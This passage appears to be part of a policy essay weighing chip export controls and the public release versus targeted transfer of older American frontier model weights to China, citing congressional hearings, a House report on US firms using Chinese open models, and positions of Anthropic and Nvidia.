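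Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the opposite view in remarks prepared for a House interview on 1 December. He argued that restricting American suppliers gives Huawei a protected market in which to build up its scale, technologies and standards. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's view that America should not sell China powerful chips. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia profits from the sales and Amodei's company competes with the Chinese laboratories that would use the chips.

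Huang's argument is weaker for model weights. A customer who builds a business on Nvidia chips has to return for more chips and for replacements when they wear out, but a Chinese company that has an American model's weights doesn't have to return to the supplier. The company could get used to American models and want the next one, but the supplier would have less leverage over it than a chipmaker would.

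The case against the sale applies more strongly to weights, because a seller can limit how many chips it ships. Washington could approve 10,000 H200s and watch the effects before approving more, but a single copy of a model can upgrade every suitable data centre in China. Weights and chips also increase each other's value. If China doubled its chips and a better model made each running copy worth 1.5 times as much, the total value of its copies would triple. A donor that shares older models therefore has more reason to enforce its limits on chips.

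People get around those limits. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Huang admitted believing that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Satellite images of sites like Horinger can't show capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, so comparisons based on buildings inside China may understate how many copies of a shared model China could run.

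Scott wanted the door to China "slammed shut", and the committee's leading Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profit ahead of national security. Neither was discussing old AI models. But if senior members of both parties object this strongly to selling China an older chip, they would probably object to giving its government an older frontier model, though a company would not need their permission to publish one.

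The H200 case also shows that a rival may turn down lagging technology, and the effect of refusing depends on the route. If Beijing refused a targeted transfer, China would stay at 80 and everyone else at 75. If it told its ministries and companies to ignore a published American model, everyone else would still rise to 90, leaving China 10 points behind. Refusing a published model would therefore hurt China more than holding chips in a Hong Kong warehouse, which gives other countries no advantage.

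### What the donor gains by publishing

A published model can win users, who build products around it, train staff to use it and often choose its next version. At the moment this helps China, because the best free models are Chinese. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, an investigation of how American companies use these models.

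The committees studied three companies. The short-term rental company Airbnb told them that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000. The third is Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

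Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. This limits what China earns from its models' popularity and makes sales figures a poor measure of how widely people use them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that estimate did not apply to all 25 families.

The committees compare these models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think models could be harder to remove, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Unlike the carriers, though, companies using the models have copies that will keep working whatever Beijing does. They could still lose access to the next version, and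 the committees note that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

The report has a political purpose. Both committee chairmen are Republicans, and the headline of the House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees call the three companies they chose as examples "illustrative, not exhaustive". The companies' use of Chinese models is good evidence that large American businesses find the models worth having, but little evidence of what share of businesses do. The evidence of Beijing's intentions is stronger, because some of it comes from China. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence",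 and researchers at a state academy have described combining cheap exports with ties that are hard to break.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, attached less importance to the spread of Chinese open models. It said that businesses had adopted them less than closed frontier models, that investors doubted they would make money, and that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open release. Lower business adoption is consistent with the House committees' findings, since a company can use a free model for customer support and pay for a better one elsewhere. The claim that laboratories were moving away from open release looks weaker now that Moonshot has released Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

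The committees want a national effort to build American models that companies can download, because they think no existing one offers businesses the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. Publishing an older frontier model would supply one quickly, since someone has already paid to train it. But the committees' findings don't show that it would win back many users. To do that, it would have to beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, which rules out most models more than a few months old, and be cheap to run. Airbnb, for example, needs a model that can answer guests and summarise complaints, and a very large one might cost several times as much without doing that any better.

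A donor could therefore gain much of this influence without publishing its most dangerous models. Customer support doesn't require the hacking or biology skills that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. A smaller American model that was cheap and easy to adapt might win more of these users than Mythos Preview, and the donor could publish the smaller model while it was still new.

A donor that publishes a strong hacking model may not be offering anything distinctive. The committees say an American developer reported in September that the newest open model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. If that is right, publishing Mythos Preview now would add little to anyone's ability to build attacks, though it might add a good deal in other areas, such as biology.

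Winning users for a model could also help set technical standards, because developers write software for the most widely used model and chipmakers tune their hardware to it. A popular Chinese model could eventually draw foreign customers towards Huawei's chips. For now, Huawei has few chips to sell them, because it has shelved its global launch to meet demand in China, which exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Many foreign users of Chinese models therefore probably run them on American hardware, and Nvidia can profit whichever country's open models become most popular.

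A targeted transfer brings almost none of this. It might please officials in Beijing, but it would not put an American model into Airbnb's software or a Kenyan university. If China used the model to improve its own open models, the transfer could even increase Chinese influence in the rest of the world.

### What each side's argument implies

Anthropic argues that democracies should aim for a 12-to-24-month lead over China in AI by 2028. It expects frontier AI to strengthen surveillance, weapons and scientific research, and thinks an authoritarian government could deploy a new military capability within weeks. It also says that China's armed forces are already using DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of drones. In its view, a close race would push laboratories on both sides to release models before testing them properly, while a large lead would give the United States more influence over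 AI safety in China. Anthropic therefore wants tighter controls on chips and an end to distillation.

That case implies firm opposition to a targeted transfer of bare weights, though the paper doesn't discuss one. If a government should not get an imitation of an American model through distillation, it should presumably not get the original either. The case against public release is less clear. In the July statement, Anthropic calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says its main worry is China building models more powerful than America's. Publishing an older American model would not bring that about by itself. But if American companies published every model after six months, China could use those models and never be more than six months behind, so a 12-month lead would be impossible however few chips China had.

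If efforts to hold China back succeeded, old models would also become more valuable to it. While China is six to eight months behind, a year-old American model gives it nothing new. If tighter controls left China 18 months behind, and the best open models were no closer to the frontier, a year-old American model would move it forward six months. A policy of publishing year-old models could therefore be harmless when the donor adopts it but undermine the donor's strategy two years later.

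A large lead might not help negotiations as much as Anthropic hopes. In Stafford and Trager's game, the leader refuses to share knowledge in exchange for restraint once the laggard is too far behind. Anthropic has a broader kind of engagement in mind, so the game doesn't refute its view, but it suggests that a larger lead is not always better.

The industry letter that Nvidia published in July argues that a country leads in AI when its factories, hospitals, farms and small businesses use it, and that owning the best model matters less. Open weights help because a company can adapt them, keep its data to itself, and avoid paying frontier prices for routine tasks. The letter cites open-source software as a precedent, which began in the 1980s as a challenge to companies that kept their code secret and now underlies most of the internet.

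The letter supports publishing American models, and by extension older ones, but not giving them only to a rival government, because a model that only the Chinese government has would not help American farms. The letter doesn't mention older frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which own many of the models that a donor would want to publish, did not sign it. Some signatories, such as Mistral and Arcee AI, publish open models themselves and might lose users to a stronger free one.

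The letter's definition of leadership also raises a problem for its conclusion. If leadership depends on how well a country uses AI, a published model most helps the country that puts it to work fastest, which could be China. Anthropic's paper warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster across its economy and security services, and Beijing has a national programme to speed adoption. American factories would get the model on the same day as Chinese ones but would not necessarily gain more from it.

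Smaller states have the clearest reason to prefer public release. A targeted transfer gives them nothing and leaves them further behind a powerful country that may be their neighbour. Public release gives them a model that no foreign government can switch off. That independence became more attractive after American allies lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Chinese open models already provide it, but an older American model would give smaller states a second supplier and, if recent enough, a better model.

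Other countries would share the dangers too. The House committees report that someone used an AI hacking tool developed in China and a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks over a few days in late September and early October. South Korea had no say in DeepSeek's decision to publish that model and would have none in an American release. A country with good defences and many software companies might accept that risk for the sake of independence. One with few engineers could face better-equipped criminals and get little use from the model.

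Full independence also requires a country to have its own chips. A country that downloads a model but rents computers from an American or Chinese cloud company can still lose access if that company closes its account, though it could move the model to another provider. Many governments could afford enough chips to run one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3, but serving a whole population would take far more.
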